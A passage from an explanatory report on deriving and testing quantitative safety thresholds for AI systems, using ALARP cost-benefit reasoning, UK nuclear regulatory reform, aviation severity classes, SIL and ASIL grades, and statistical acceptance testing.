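The next measure, better floor sensors, would cut expected deaths from 0.0005 to 0.0003 a year, averting 0.004 deaths over 20 years. That is worth £8,000, so the operator has to spend up to £24,000. If the sensors cost £90,000, the operator can stop, and the tolerable level for this warehouse is 0.0005 deaths a year. The level therefore depends on the available measures and their prices, and it falls when sensors get cheap enough.

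An engineer needs this expressed as a failure rate. A dangerous failure here is one in which a robot fails to stop for a person, and suppose one in ten of these is fatal. The warehouse can then have at most 0.005 dangerous failures a year. If its 50 robots each run 4,000 hours a year, the required level is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per robot-hour. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take 120 million robot-hours without a dangerous failure, or 600 years at this warehouse. Weighing costs and benefits can therefore set a sensible requirement that the site cannot realistically confirm.

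### When the risk estimate is wrong

The answer depends heavily on the first number in the calculation, which for many AI systems could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| If the true risk is | Deaths averted in 20 years | Value | Operator has to spend up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the estimate | 0.003 | £6,000 | £18,000 |
| As estimated | 0.03 | £60,000 | £180,000 |
| Ten times the estimate | 0.3 | £600,000 | £1.8 million |

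The £100,000 stop system is compulsory in the last two cases but not in the first. Working backwards from the price is a useful check. At that price, the system is worth requiring if it averts at least 0.017 deaths over 20 years, or 0.00083 a year. The operator estimated 0.0015 a year, so the decision changes if that estimate is more than 1.8 times too high. If the system cost £5,000, the operator would have to install it in all three cases, without needing to settle the estimate.

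Cautious estimates don't fully solve this problem. ONR wants best estimates when inspectors compare a plant with the limits, because the limits came from real industrial data. It accepts reasonably conservative assumptions where a best estimate isn't practicable. But a pessimistic figure for one component, like an optimistic one, can draw money away from another that needs it more.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows how an implausibly low failure rate for software can misdirect safety work. In its example, an accident happens if a piece of software and a mechanical part both fail, or if a third component fails alone. The mechanical part has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third component 10⁻⁵. Analysts who can't measure the software's failure rate often assign it an implausibly low one, such as 10⁻³¹. The pair then looks almost perfect,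 so they concentrate on improving the third component. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the pair fails at a rate of about 10⁻⁴, ten times that of the third component, and the analysts should concentrate on the pair instead.

Ashmore, who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, thinks an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is often good enough for such decisions. That accuracy would be enough in his example, but the warehouse operator needs a more accurate estimate because the stop system's price falls between the limits in the table.

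### What waiting costs

ALARP compares the cost of a safety measure with the risk it removes. It does not explicitly count what the public loses while a useful system waits for approval.

The Taskforce wants the government to count this loss when it decides what risk is tolerable. One reactor at Hinkley Point C, a station under construction in south-west England, should produce about 12 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The Taskforce estimates that generating the same amount from gas would emit 4.8 million tonnes of carbon. Regulators could not weigh this in individual decisions. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) sets out the UK government's plan to let ONR consider climate, national security and economic growth.

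Such a calculation depends on what would otherwise happen. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. This is a strong objection to the figure of 4.8 million tonnes. If a delay to the reactor led someone to build wind farms sooner, the delay would add less carbon than the comparison with gas suggests. An AI system's benefit should likewise be measured against the best alternative that people would actually use.

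Suppose a medical triage system would prevent ten deaths a year and cause one. Two more years of testing and repair would cut the deaths it causes to 0.1 a year. The delay would lose 18 lives, because the system would have saved a net nine in each of those years. The repairs would then save an extra 0.9 lives a year, so the system would have to stay in service for 20 years to make up for the delay. Few AI models last that long. But if the unrepaired system would in fact cause ten deaths a year, releasing it early would save nobody on balance, and the delay would lose no lives. A regulator who counts only the benefits of early release assumes the developer's safety estimate is right, which the tests are meant to check.

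The total also leaves out who gains and who loses. The patients the triage system saves are mostly not the ones it harms, and the company selling it earns money from both groups. Workers and neighbours bear most of the accident risk from a nuclear plant, while electricity customers across the country share the benefit.

### Objections to the method

Every safety budget already puts a price on life, which is the best reply to the many people who object to doing so. If one agency spends £10 million for each death it prevents while another turns down measures that would prevent a death for £1 million each, moving £10 million from the first to the second would prevent nine more deaths. Leaving out the figure makes such waste harder to see. As the medical device rules showed, it can also encourage companies to keep their real reasons for not reducing risk further out of the safety file.

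The reply works less well for harms that people don't usually trade for money. Teichmann notes that the EU AI Act treats discrimination and loss of privacy as risks but sets no numerical threshold for them. He considers how much bias is acceptable to be a political and ethical question, which no survey of what people would pay can settle.

Expected deaths also don't show how a risk is distributed. The warehouse's original 0.002 deaths a year, spread evenly over 100 workers, is an annual risk of 1 in 50,000 for each, which is well inside the tolerable region. If the whole risk fell on one maintenance engineer, it would be 1 in 500, above the limit for workers. The operator would then have to reduce the risk or stop the work, even if the cost-benefit calculation did not justify the stop system. The upper limit therefore prevents the worst form of unfairness, but it doesn't help people who each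 bear a smaller risk and get no benefit from it. Compensation or a say in the decision would help them more than a different threshold.

Catastrophes are harder to weigh. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 1,000 people has the same average death toll as a 1 in 100 chance of killing one, but only the first could destroy a town. ONR addresses this with its separate limits for accidents that kill 100 or more. It also asks operators to show that large or early releases of radioactivity are "practically eliminated", meaning either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. A probability calculation alone is not enough to show that a release is extremely unlikely.

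The calculation hardly works for the largest losses, because the answer depends almost entirely on a guessed probability. If the annual chance of killing all 8 billion people alive is 1 in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 deaths a year. At £2 million per death, society should pay £16 billion a year to remove the risk, before any disproportion factor. If the chance is 1 in a billion, the figure is £16 million. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two probabilities. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and the fact that nobody would be left to correct a mistake.

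When nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, a regulator can still work out how likely it would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. If that probability is far below any that informed people would defend, the precaution is worth taking. If it falls in the middle of the range they would defend, this method doesn't settle the question. A regulator can also consider how bad the harm could get before asking how likely it is. ONR lets inspectors concentrate on the hazard itself when it is high or when knowledge of the risk is uncertain. For an AI system, that could mean limiting what it controls.

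### The dispute over Britain's nuclear rules

Between 2025 and 2026, Britain, which developed this method, debated whether the method had become too strict. The Taskforce concluded that ALARP sometimes worked as a "ratchet", requiring ever lower risks for negligible benefit. It blamed both regulators and companies for focusing on "as low as" and neglecting "reasonably practicable".

Its main example was the lower radiation target for members of the public near a nuclear site in normal operation. This was 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year, and ONR derived it from two assumptions. The first was that a 1 in a million annual risk of death is broadly acceptable. The second was the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation, however small, adds a risk in proportion to its size. The model puts this at a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, so

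0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 mSv

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv. The legal limit for the public is 1 mSv a year.

The arithmetic is correct. The same model converts the legal limit for workers, 20 mSv a year, into a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is exactly the HSE's upper limit. The disagreement is about the purpose of the lower figure. Defenders of the old guidance said its only purpose was to show inspectors when to stop pressing. But ONR named these figures "basic safety objectives" and wrote that they reflected modern standards and expectations, and the Taskforce found that both companies and regulators treated them as targets.

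The best evidence for a ratchet comes from 2006, when the regulator lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen. ONR notes that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. The regulator had come to expect the industry's improved performance, whether or not the next reduction was worth its cost. The comparison with natural radiation is weaker evidence, because a high natural dose does not reduce the extra risk from a power station.

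The Taskforce recommended that the government, not the regulators, define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, because this is a judgment about how society values the benefits and dangers. It also wanted ministers to direct regulators to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to.

The government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in principle at the November 2025 Budget and published its detailed response in March 2026. Minhinick (2026) notes in *Building our nuclear nation* that the government will not carry out all of them as proposed. It promised an expert panel on tolerable risk, which would also consider the proposed direction to regulators, but ruled out changes to the linear no-threshold model, the legal dose limits and the HSE's general framework. With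 these unchanged, the old derivation still gives 0.02 mSv, so reform has to change either how regulators derive their targets or how they use them.

ONR's draft replaces the "basic safety objective" with a "regulatory focus level", which inspectors should not treat as a target. If a credible estimate puts the risk below this level, they should not seek further improvements. This removes much of the pressure to keep lowering risk without declaring a higher risk acceptable. The employer's legal duty below that level stays the same, so a cautious company may carry on as before.

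*A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) says that the Taskforce's proposed definition of gross disproportion matters well beyond nuclear power, and that the UK's highest court examined the test in 2011. The law does not define the term, and the government's policy paper describes the test almost backwards, as whether the *benefit* is grossly disproportionate to the cost.

Ministers promised that the definition would not reduce protection, but that depends on how much companies spend now. In the warehouse example, cutting the factor from 3 to 1.5 would lower the spending limit to £90,000, so the operator could leave out the £100,000 stop system. A definition can only save money without removing legally required protection if companies already spend more than the test demands. The Taskforce believes that nuclear companies often do.

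Progress has been slow. The government had promised the panel's findings by June 2026. By 30 September, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Key clarifications, including some on the definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late. ONR consulted on its draft from 27 July to 18 September and expects to publish the final version in December (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

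Stirling and Johnstone reject the reforms more broadly. They argue that the government relies on assumption, plays down safety risks and denies that there are any trade-offs. The last charge fits the government better than the Taskforce, which listed the need to acknowledge trade-offs among its principles. In its paper, the government denies any conflict between protecting habitats and building infrastructure on time.

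The United States may go further than Britain. The Taskforce reports that a presidential order on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission signals an intention to move away from the linear no-threshold model. The order also targets the American counterpart of ALARP, the rule that doses be as low as reasonably *achievable*. Britain is keeping its estimate of the harm and reconsidering how much harm to tolerate, whereas the United States is reconsidering the estimate itself. Money spent on reducing very small doses would save nobody if those doses turned out to be harmless, but if they are harmful, dropping the model would leave the deaths uncounted without preventing them. Britain's approach at least keeps the assumed risk visible to anyone who disagrees with the decision.

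### Applying the method to AI

Teichmann treats the AI Act's banned uses as unacceptable risks, its high-risk uses as tolerable, and uses that require at most a notice to users as broadly acceptable. The comparison explains the law's structure well, but it cannot be used to set a threshold. The British regions depend on an estimated chance of death, while the Act mostly sorts systems by what people use them for, so a good recruitment tool and a terrible one fall into the same tier.

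British employers often show that a risk is ALARP by following relevant good practice, meaning established standards and methods that control the risk proportionately. The Taskforce thinks the nuclear sector applies such practice too rigidly, but many developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have little settled practice to apply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems and that there is no stable scientific consensus to replace them. It also describes emerging safety practices that conflict with established risk management. A frontier developer therefore cannot show that a risk is ALARP just by showing that competitors follow the same practices.

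For a narrow system with a known way of hurting people, such as the warehouse robots, the developer can do the full calculation and a regulator can reasonably ask for it. The developer should state the assumed failure rate, the value placed on a death, the disproportion factor and the cost of the first measure it rejected. An outsider can then vary any of the four and see whether the decision changes.

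## Grading the thresholds by severity

The warehouse calculation set one limit for one kind of accident. Most systems can fail in several ways, some much worse than others, and a limit strict enough for the worst failure would waste money on the mild ones. Engineers therefore grade failures by severity and permit a lower failure rate for each more serious class. Weighing costs against benefits can also show how much lower the rate should be from one class to the next.

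### How much stricter should the limit be?

The derivation below and its figures are illustrative and come from no standard. Suppose people will use a system N times, and each use has a probability p of a failure that costs L. The expected loss is N × p × L. Suppose also that each tenfold cut in p costs the developer the same amount, c. The total cost is then

c × log₁₀(1/p) + N × p × L

and it is lowest at

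p = c / (2.3 × N × L)

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. Ten times the loss calls for a tenth of the failure probability.

With c = $1 million and N = 10,000, the best p is about 4 in 100,000 for a failure that costs $1 million, and about 4 in 10 million for one that costs $100 million. As a quick check on the first figure, cutting p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 costs $1 million and prevents $9 million of expected losses. The next tenfold cut would also cost $1 million but prevent only $900,000, so it isn't worth making.

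At the best p, the expected loss is c/2.3, or about $430,000 here, however bad a single failure is. The developer keeps spending to prevent serious failures until their expected loss is no higher than that of mild ones. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) gives example targets for chemical and gas plants that follow nearly the same pattern. Accidents that kill up to three people should happen less than 3 times in a million years, and accidents that kill four or five people should happen less than 2 times. Multiplying each target by the highest death toll in its class gives about one death per 100,000 years in both cases.

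### When someone has to demonstrate the level

That rule counts only the cost of making the system better. If a regulator also wants a demonstration, the developer has to run about 3/p trials without a failure to rule out a higher failure probability with 95% confidence. If each trial costs k, and testing is the main expense, the total cost is

3k/p + N × p × L

which is lowest at

p = √(3k / (N × L))

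Now a hundredfold loss justifies only a tenfold stricter level. In the first formula every tenfold cut costs the same, whereas here each one costs ten times as much as the last. With trials at $10 each and the other figures unchanged, the two formulas give these levels:

| Loss per failure | Best p, counting only the cost of improvement | Best p, counting only the cost of testing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
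| $1 million | 4.3 in 100,000 | 5.5 in 100,000 | 1.3 |
| $100 million | 4.3 in 10 million | 5.5 in a million | 13 |
| $10 billion | 4.3 in a billion | 5.5 in 10 million | 126 |

For the $100 million failure, demonstrating the stricter level would take 6.9 million trials. This would raise the cost of testing from $5.5 million to $69 million and reduce expected losses by about $5 million. Counting both kinds of cost together changes little. The best levels are then about 8 in 100,000 for the $1 million failure and 6 in a million for the $100 million failure.

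The gap between the columns grows with the size of the loss, so tests fall furthest short for the worst failures. The looser figure marks the point where further testing is no longer worthwhile, but it doesn't mean the hazard is more acceptable.

Both formulas simplify a great deal. The first assumes that every tenfold cut costs the same, but the debugging records described earlier suggest that later cuts cost more, which would justify looser limits for the worst failures. A cheap, independent backup would justify tighter ones. The second formula assumes that the system fails as often as the test allows, although the true rate may be far lower. It also assumes that the system passes, but a system that only just meets the required level would very probably fail the test. The developer therefore has to build in a margin, and the formula leaves out its cost. Trials may also cost more for more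 severe failures, because the situations that lead to disasters are hard to stage.

The formulas work only when losses add up. They apply only if the remaining uses continue after a failure, but a disaster can end all use of a product. Like the warehouse calculation, they also don't account for who bears the risk, so the limit on the risk to one person still has to apply separately.

### Aviation's severity classes

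The best-known severity scale comes from aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, sorts possible failures into five classes by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
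| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The limit falls by a factor of a million from minor to catastrophic failures. Under the first formula, that would be appropriate if costs ranged from $1,000 for a disrupted flight to $1 billion for a lost airliner, which is plausible. Under the second, the same range would justify a factor of only 1,000. Aviation can lower its limits more steeply because it doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the lowest rates by testing.

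The FAA traces these figures, which nobody derived by weighing costs, to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total proved impractical, so they assumed no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion hours. Rushby reconstructs the same number from the size of a fleet.

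A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has never been sufficient by itself. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. The FAA also doesn't accept the calculation if experience shows that the failure can happen. Designers therefore make sure that a catastrophe would take a combination of failures. If a part fails once in a million hours, and its backup is broken without anyone noticing for at most a thousandth of the time, the chance of losing both is about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Service records can support each of those two figures far more easily than they can support the combined probability.

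Multiplying the failure probabilities of two parts is valid only if the parts fail independently, and the guidance calls for separate analyses of shared causes such as fire, maintenance errors and design mistakes. Running two copies of the same neural network would not lower the probability of failure, because an input that causes an error in one causes the same error in the other.

For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, the FAA accepts disciplined development methods, which must be more rigorous the more severe the possible failure. A failure's severity class determines both the allowed failure rate and the engineering effort required.

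### Safety integrity levels

Process plants grade protective functions, such as an automatic shutdown, by safety integrity level (SIL). The international standard IEC 61508 and its version for process plants, IEC 61511, define four levels. Foord and colleagues point out that each level has two meanings. For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, the level is a range for the probability of failure on demand. For one that acts more often or continuously, it is a range for the rate of dangerous failures.

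| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The warehouse robots in the previous section had to stay below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, so their stopping function would need SIL 3.

To assign a grade, analysts estimate how often an accident would happen without the safety function, decide how often they can tolerate it, and subtract what other protections contribute. The safety function has to provide the rest. Take an invented example in which the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once every ten years, and the operator can tolerate 5 explosions per 100,000 years. The shutdown system may fail with a probability of at most

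(5 × 10⁻⁵ per year) / (0.1 per year) = 5 × 10⁻⁴

or 5 in 10,000, which falls in SIL 3. The specification should give this figure as well as the grade. A system that only just qualifies for SIL 3 fails almost once in 1,000 demands, which would allow nearly twice the tolerable number of explosions.

The tolerable accident rate can come from a limit on deaths. The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *Answers to Examples* uses a limit of one death per 100,000 years for a dangerous event that would kill someone one time in ten, so the event may happen at most once in 10,000 years. Without protection, the process would cause the event once in 20 years, so the protection may fail at most 2 times in 1,000, which is SIL 2.

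Other protections can lower the required grade. According to Foord and colleagues, a relief valve usually earns credit for cutting the risk by a factor of at least 100. If the vessel has an independent relief valve, the shutdown system can be allowed to fail 5 times in 100, which is only SIL 1. Plants rarely need the higher grades. In their figures for a fairly typical offshore gas platform, 281 of 300 safety functions needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. Foord and colleagues recommend treating a requirement for SIL 3 or 4 as a reason to examine the basic design, because the plant may depend too heavily on one safety system.

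A SIL also applies to a function in a particular use, not to a piece of equipment. Foord and colleagues describe a function that breaks down once in 50 years on average. It reaches SIL 1 against a hazard that occurs 25 times a year, and SIL 3 against a second hazard that occurs once in ten years, because the frequent hazard reveals a breakdown within about two weeks, usually before the rare one occurs. This reasoning holds for parts that break, but the frequent hazard would not reveal a software fault that only the rare one triggers.

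### Automotive levels

The car industry adapted IEC 61508 into its own standard, ISO 26262, which has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A, the least demanding, to D. A grade below these covers hazards that need only ordinary quality management. The level depends on how badly a malfunction could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily a typical driver could avoid the harm. Loss of braking on all wheels is an ASIL D hazard, and headlights are typically ASIL B.

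The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, considers it a strength that ISO 26262 separates the level of a hazard from a probabilistic failure rate. The standard sets numerical limits mainly for random hardware failures. Texas Instruments (2020) lists these limits as 100 FIT for ASIL B and C and 10 FIT for ASIL D. One FIT is one failure in a billion hours (In Compliance Magazine), so ASIL D allows 10⁻⁸ hardware failures an hour. Although ASIL B and C have the same limit, ASIL C requires the car's electronics to detect or tolerate a larger share of faults.

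The three scales therefore measure different things. Aviation's classes describe how bad a failure would be, and a SIL describes how much more protection is needed. An ASIL also takes into account the driver's ability to prevent harm, which can lower the rating, but not for a car without a driver. Published tables that equate ASIL D with SIL 3 are rough guides at best and don't justify applying a failure rate from one scale to another.

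### Do the prescribed methods deliver the failure rate?

Engineers can estimate hardware failure rates from records of broken parts. Software doesn't break in this way, so IEC 61508 and similar standards prescribe stricter development methods for each higher grade. This makes it easy for a company to claim that software developed by the SIL 3 methods fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

Bertolino and Strigini call this inference "unjustifiable" in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (1998). An assessor seldom has records showing that one development process leaves fewer defects than another, and even with them wouldn't know how often the remaining defects cause failures. Rushby's objection to aviation's software guidelines, that nobody derived the failure rates from the lists of objectives, applies to SILs too.

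In the opinion piece *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) says that nobody has ever shown a reliable correlation between following a development process and the quality of the product. Even the best results he knew of, from the British company Praxis, included about six defects in a helicopter landing system (0.22 per thousand lines) and four in a smart card project (0.04 per thousand lines). He accepts that rigorous mathematical methods eliminate whole classes of errors, but he advises developers to stop claiming extremely low failure rates, whichever method they use.

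Defenders of the grades can reply that the methods serve a different purpose. In the experience of Bertolino and Strigini, which they admit is limited, the people who build and approve critical software see an extra check as a way to raise the chance that the program has no dangerous defects at all. If that chance is P, and a defective program fails with probability θ each time it runs, the chance of T runs without a failure is

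P + (1 − P) × (1 − θ)^T

which, as in Rushby's argument about perfect software, can never be lower than P. They apply this to an airliner type that makes 3.6 million flights in its lifetime. Showing that its software fails at most once in 10 million flights leaves a 30% chance of at least one failure. A justified 90% confidence that the software has no dangerous defects would reduce that to 10% or less. For a system in a million cars making 3 billion trips, even one failure per billion trips leaves a 95% chance of at least one.

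This is a good argument for prescribing methods, but it doesn't restore the failure rate. To put a value on P for each grade, someone would have to count how many programs developed by that grade's methods turned out to be free of dangerous defects. Bertolino and Strigini found that nobody was collecting such statistics. High values of P are plausible only for the small, simple programs mentioned earlier and for a narrow kind of failure that a proof rules out.

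Testing is therefore still necessary at every grade, because even a high P does not measure how bad the program is if it does have a defect. The Space Shuttle's software, as first delivered, had a fault with a more than 1 in 100 chance of disrupting its start-up. The guidance system of the first Ariane 5 rocket was certain to fail in flight, and a single realistic test would have shown this.

Aviation has a stronger defence of its figures, which the FAA has kept since Concorde because aircraft systems remain acceptably safe in service. That record supports the combination of backups, methods and numbers as a whole, applied to designs that mostly changed gradually. It doesn't show that the methods would work as well for a new technology.

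### Grades for AI systems

The defense of prescribed methods is weakest for AI, since it relies on the system having some chance of being perfect, which nobody can claim for a large neural network. A grade also needs an agreed list of methods, which Ziosi and colleagues found lacking for frontier AI in 2026.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) also objects to the numbers. She argues that failure-rate methods suit hardware, whose parts fail at random, while software and AI fail systematically because of their design. The 2025 braking study takes the opposite view. Both positions have some merit. As Littlewood's account of chance in software implies, a systematic fault still causes failures at some rate, which a threshold can limit. But the rate doesn't identify the design flaw behind the failures, and it can change abruptly when the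 inputs change.

Khlaaf would first define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, which engineers of automated vehicles call its operational design domain. She considers the risks of general-purpose models impossible to assess without this definition, because the models have too many possible uses. SILs likewise apply to a function in a particular use, so a SIL 2 requirement makes sense for a function that stops a language model from opening a valve, but not for the model itself.

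A designer can also avoid grading the AI. Under IEC 61511, a plant's ordinary control system has no safety functions with a SIL, and separate equipment provides the graded protection. Suppose an AI model takes over control of the pressure vessel described above. If tests show that it lets the pressure rise dangerously no more than once in ten years, the shutdown system still needs SIL 3. If tests can show only that this happens no more than once a year, the shutdown system may fail at most 5 times in 100,000 demands, which is SIL 4. Plants rarely need that grade, so the operator should probably redesign the process or restrict what the model can control. Showing the ten-year rate with 95% confidence takes 30 plant-years without a dangerous rise, and showing the one-year rate takes three, so less testing of the AI means a more demanding shutdown system. The shutdown system must also be independent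 of the model and use its own sensors.

### The EU AI Act's risk classes

The EU AI Act also has tiers, but it doesn't assign failure rates to them. The top two are the banned uses and the high-risk systems described earlier. The high-risk tier also includes safety components of certain regulated products, and its providers must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. For a third group, which includes chatbots and tools that make deepfakes, the main duty is to disclose that AI is involved. Most other systems carry few or no specific duties. AI developers' own capability tiers likewise base safeguards on what a model can do, not on how often it fails.

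Classes based on use usually let a company work out its duties before it has any failure data. They can also cover harms such as discrimination, for which there is no agreed value of L. But they are coarse, because the same duties apply to a hiring tool that screens a hundred people a year and to one that screens a million, although the expected harm may differ by a factor of 10,000.

Aviation grades each way a system can fail, so one system can have both minor and catastrophic failure conditions. The Act assigns a single class to the whole system. The provider of a high-risk system must still choose the "probabilistic thresholds" that Article 9 requires for testing, and could grade them by the severity of each failure, as aviation does. The hospitals described earlier required no more than one dangerous error per million referrals. If such an error costs £2 million and a needless urgent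 appointment costs £200, the needless appointment is 10,000 times less serious. Under the first formula, and if both kinds of error cost the same to reduce, the system may then cause one needless appointment per hundred referrals. The developer's test on 30,000 referrals is easily large enough to check that limit, but it is 100 times too small to check the limit on dangerous errors.

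## Testing whether a system meets its threshold

The developer of the hospitals' referral system tested it on 30,000 referrals, found no dangerous errors and could then rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000. That sample size comes from a short calculation that anyone planning an acceptance test can do before the first trial. The same calculation gives the chance that the test will reject a good system.

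### The failure-free rule

A trial is one use of the system that either succeeds or fails, such as one referral or one emergency shutdown. Suppose the system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't change the odds for the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If the threshold is a failure probability of p per trial and a system must complete n trials without failure to pass, a system at the threshold has about an e^(−np) chance of passing. This chance falls to 5% when np reaches 3.0, so the test needs about 3/p trials for 95% confidence and about 4.6/p for 99%. If the plan allows one failure, the chance of passing is about e^(−np) × (1 + np), and 95% confidence requires about 4.7/p trials.

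| Threshold | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure allowed, 95% confidence | Time for the first test at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 470 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 | 3.5 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 5 weeks |
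| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million | 11 months |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million | 9.5 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion | 95 years |

The same figures give the hours of testing needed to confirm a failure rate per hour. Thomas (2020) estimates in *What do we know about software reliability?* that confirming a rate of one failure per 1,000 hours at 99% confidence takes about 200 days. Confirming a rate of one failure per 10,000 hours would take more than five years on a single machine.

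Rushby puts the practical limit of this kind of testing at about 1 in 10,000. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of that size on the protection software at Sizewell B, using 46,000 demands.

A system exactly at the threshold would pass a test with 95% confidence only one time in 20. This doesn't mean that a system that has passed is 95% likely to meet the threshold.

### The chance of rejecting a good system

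A system that fails once in 100,000 trials is ten times better than a threshold of 1 in 10,000. Over 30,000 trials it will fail 0.3 times on average, so the chance that it fails at least once, and therefore fails the test, is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. To have a 95% chance of passing, the system would have to be nearly 60 times better than the threshold.

A longer test that allows a few failures is kinder to good systems and just as strict with bad ones. These are the figures for a threshold of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence:

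| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of rejecting a system twice as good as the threshold | Chance of rejecting a system ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 69% | 8% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 61% | 3% |

If trials are cheap and a rejection is expensive, the developer should pay for the longer test, but everyone has to agree on the length before testing starts. Suppose a tester plans 30,000 trials, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 47,000 under the one-failure rule. A system exactly at the threshold would then have nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

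Repeated attempts weaken the test even more. A system at the threshold has a 40% chance of passing the failure-free test at least once in ten fresh attempts, and a regulator who sees only the successful attempt can't tell that there were others. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require the developer to register each one before it starts. It should also state what counts as a trial and as a failure, where the cases come from, who judges the outputs and which version is being tested.

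Developers usually want to repair a system that has failed and test it again. The cautious approach described earlier is to treat the repaired system as new. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a stricter rule, proposed by Littlewood and Wright in 1997, that still counts the failure and assumes the repair had no effect.

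In one example, a program that never fails passes after 4,602 demands, and one that fails once passes after 9,229 in total. A program that failed on its 1,000th demand would have to handle another 8,229, compared with 4,602 if the count restarted.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

Suppose developers submit 100 systems for the 30,000-trial test. Ten of them fail on average once in 100,000 trials, and the other 90 fail slightly more often than the threshold of 1 in 10,000. About seven of the ten pass, along with four or five of the 90. Nearly four in ten of the approved systems miss the threshold, even though the test worked as designed.

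Bayesian methods deal with this by including what the assessor believed before the test. Normally the assessor has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few can justify so much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few probabilities and fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the system.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review a basic version. The assessor states a probability θ that the system's failure probability is no higher than some goal ε, which is stricter than the threshold b. In the least favourable case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that doesn't is just worse than the threshold, where a test is least likely to expose it. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the system meets the threshold is then at least

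θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If the threshold is 1 failure in 10,000 trials and the goal is 1 in 100,000, an assessor who starts 90% confident that the system meets the goal needs about 8,300 failure-free trials to become 95% confident that it meets the threshold. One who starts at 50% needs 33,000, and one who starts at 10% needs 57,000. The usual 30,000 trials therefore suit an assessor who already thought the system about as likely as not to meet the goal. An assessor has little basis for that belief about a large neural network, and so should plan a longer test.

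If the goal is no stricter than the threshold, the formula gives θ for every n, so trials without failures don't raise the result. For such trials to help, the assessor needs some reason to think that the system is comfortably better than required.

Salako and Muhammad show how much the unstated details of an assessor's belief can matter. They consider a claim that a program has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands without failing. If the assessor treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, supporting the claim takes 4,602 failure-free demands. They then keep only three probabilities from that belief: that the failure probability is below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, or above 1 in 10,000. Under the least favourable belief that fits those three probabilities, supporting the same claim takes 46,861 failure-free demands. If the program fails once during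 testing, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320 demands.
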